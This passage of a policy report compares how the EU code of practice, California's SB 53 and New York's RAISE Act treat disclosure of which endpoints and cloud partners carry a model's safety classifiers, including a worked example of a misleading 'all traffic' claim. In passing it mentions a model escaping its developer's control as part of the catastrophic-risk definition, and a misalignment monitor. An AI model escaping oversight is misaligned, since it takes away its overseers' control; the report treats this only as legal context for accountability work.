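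The developer would still have to list the cloud service in documentation separate from its Model Report. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) provides a form on which developers list every distribution channel, such as an API or an enterprise product, and the level of access each one gives. EU and national authorities see that list only on request. Companies that build on the model get their own list of the channels open to them. The form does not show which safeguards apply to each channel, so an official would have to compare it with the Model Report.

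A company that builds on the model can ask for further information it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and the developer normally has 14 days to answer. The maker of a medical app on Bedrock might use this to ask which classifiers run there. The developer could reply that a classifier is not part of the model, or that the details are a trade secret, and the code does not settle either point.

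The code is more specific about products that a signatory runs itself. The signatory's monitoring after release must include the model as it works inside those products. The code has no equivalent requirement for products run by a partner, although signatories must gather information about the model's effects more generally.

A signatory must update its Model Report when something seriously weakens the case that the risk is acceptable, such as a change in how others integrate the model or a serious incident that nearly happened. The developer's safety margin must also allow for mitigations being "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". Deactivation occurred, for example, on the contractor platforms where Anthropic's biological classifiers were off until April 2026. Whether discovering this would require an update depends on how much it weakened the original case, and Anthropic still rated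 the risk as low.

The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those that national security law requires. Signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. The summary needs only a high-level description of the mitigations, and signatories may remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken a safeguard if published. A public card that doesn't mention partner clouds would therefore probably comply, even if the confidential report had to cover them.

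CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, writes that signatories to the code enjoy a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume they comply with the AI Act. But the code includes a caveat that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The two statements are compatible if regulators presume compliance but can drop that presumption when the facts contradict it.

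### California's SB 53

California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text.

A developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Every report has to give:

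- the developer's website and a way to contact it
- the release date, supported languages and types of output
- the intended uses, and any restrictions or conditions that apply generally

Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, state how far outside evaluators took part, and describe the other steps they took under their own safety framework. A system card that contains all this counts as the report.

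The statute's list of required information does not include access routes or where a safeguard runs, so a card that doesn't mention cloud partners complies with the letter of the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) likewise treats cards that already contain the listed information as sufficient. This is a law firm's interpretation, but it follows the statute closely.

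Under this law, "deploy" means letting outsiders use, change or copy a model, or build it into their own software, so it covers sales through Amazon as well as ChatGPT. But the duty to report arises from deploying a new or substantially modified model, so offering the same model on another cloud platform a month after launch would not by itself require a new report. The duties fall on whoever trained the model, so AWS has no reporting duty for Claude under this law when it runs Claude and its classifiers on Bedrock, although it may have duties for models it trains itself.

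Access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model does not count as deployment. Anthropic's contractor platforms would probably be excluded for this reason, since the contractors were rating answers to improve the models. Large developers must still assess catastrophic risk from internal use and send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months, but those summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

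A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it, which can indirectly create a coverage duty. If a developer promised in its framework to run classifiers on every commercial endpoint, leaving one out would be a violation. If it promised only "appropriate safeguards", the same gap would be much harder to challenge. The law therefore gives developers some reason to keep their frameworks vague, though customers and regulators may press them for more detail.

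Frontier developers may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make one about how they implement or comply with their framework. Neither ban applies to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

Catastrophic risk here covers only single incidents that involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. In the incident, a model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escape its developer's or user's control. A misleading claim about self-harm refusals would fall outside this definition. So might a claim about a classifier that stops human hackers, because the cyberattack clause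 concerns a model acting without supervision. The ban on misstating compliance with a framework could still cover the hacking claim.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that lawmakers added the good-faith exception during drafting and reduced the maximum from $10 million. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

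### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments, signed on 27 March 2026, brought the act into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

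The amended text in New York State Senate's *S. 8828* matches California's law in its definition of "deploy", the required contents of a transparency report, the treatment of system cards and the ban on misleading statements. A card that does not mention cloud partners would therefore comply in New York too. But New York requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in their framework, while California requires a description of their approach. A regulator could argue that a detailed account of mitigations should include where they run, but the text does not explicitly require this.

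The act sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Private individuals cannot sue under it. Large developers must also file a statement with the state every two years that lists their names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not their products.

New York's financial regulator could require more, because the act gives it broad rulemaking power. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that the regulator may consider additional publication requirements. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that the Attorney General had set up a dedicated enforcement team and that developers could begin to register. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the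 Frontier* (2026).

| | EU code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Model, including versions with different safeguards | New or substantially modified model | New or substantially modified model |
| Must the developer list access routes? | Yes, but not publicly | No | No |
| Must it describe differences in safeguards? | Yes, between versions, to the AI Office | No | No |
| Could a public card omit cloud partners? | Probably | Yes | Yes |
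| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

### A card that claims "all traffic"

Suppose a large developer's card opens with "Our biological-weapons classifier screens all traffic to the model." Eighty pages later, a paragraph about the API states that the classifier does not run on the batch endpoint, which processes large files of requests overnight. The ban is worded the same way in California and New York, so the same analysis applies in both states.

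The sentence is about managing a catastrophic risk, and it is false when read alone. Whether it is materially false is less certain, because neither law defines the term. Lawyers usually call a statement material if it would affect a reasonable person's decision. An exclusion that an attacker could seek out would probably meet that test, even if the endpoint carries little traffic.

The card is arguably misleading because journalists quote the summary in its opening pages, and a busy customer may read nothing else. The laws prohibit individual misleading statements, not just documents that mislead as a whole. The developer knew about the exclusion, since it wrote the later paragraph, and could have corrected the summary by adding four words, "except the batch endpoint."

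The developer would answer that a fair reader takes the card as a whole. Both states expressly allow the required information to appear within a larger document. The developer would also argue that printing an exclusion is evidence of good faith, since a company trying to hide it would be unlikely to print it, and that a summary can't include every qualification.

The statement must have been reasonable as well as made in good faith. An absolute word such as "all" is hard to defend when the developer knows of an exception, and disclosing the exception on a later page helps only readers who reach that page. The developer would still have a credible defence, but its strength would depend on where the exception appeared.

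| Where the exclusion appears | Case that the claim misleads |
|---|---|
| In the next sentence | Very weak |
| On a later page, with a pointer from the summary | Weak |
| On a later page, with no pointer | Arguable |
| Only in technical documentation elsewhere | Strong |
| Nowhere | Strongest, unless the developer reasonably believed the claim |

The ban also covers statements outside system cards. If the developer repeated "all traffic" in a launch announcement without the exclusion, having disclosed it on a later page of the card would be a weaker defence. OpenAI's headline about its misalignment monitor differs from the invented headline because OpenAI's stated reason for excluding an API may make its headline accurate.

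A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, worries that the law's ban on false statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. The worry is well founded for coverage, because a developer can meet the reporting duty without naming its endpoints, and naming them creates a risk of getting one wrong. Requiring developers to state coverage would remove the advantage of leaving it out.

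### Outside checks

None of the three regimes provides for a routine audit of whether a safeguard runs where the developer says it does. The EU code comes closest by requiring that independent evaluators get access to the most capable version of a model on the market and to the version with the fewest safety mitigations. This is a good way to learn what the model can do and what the safeguards add, but to check coverage, an evaluator would have to send the same test requests through each endpoint and compare the results.

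California and New York require large developers to report how much outside evaluators were involved, but a developer could truthfully report that none were. Another New York bill, which the State Senate lists as referred to committee, deals with having a third party verify that a developer follows its own framework. The verifier would examine coverage only if the framework contained a commitment about it.

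Business customers can address some of this through their contracts. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* advises employers to ask their AI vendors whether they comply with SB 53. A vendor can truthfully answer yes without knowing which classifiers run on the endpoint it uses, so a customer that depends on a particular safeguard should name both the safeguard and the endpoint when it asks.
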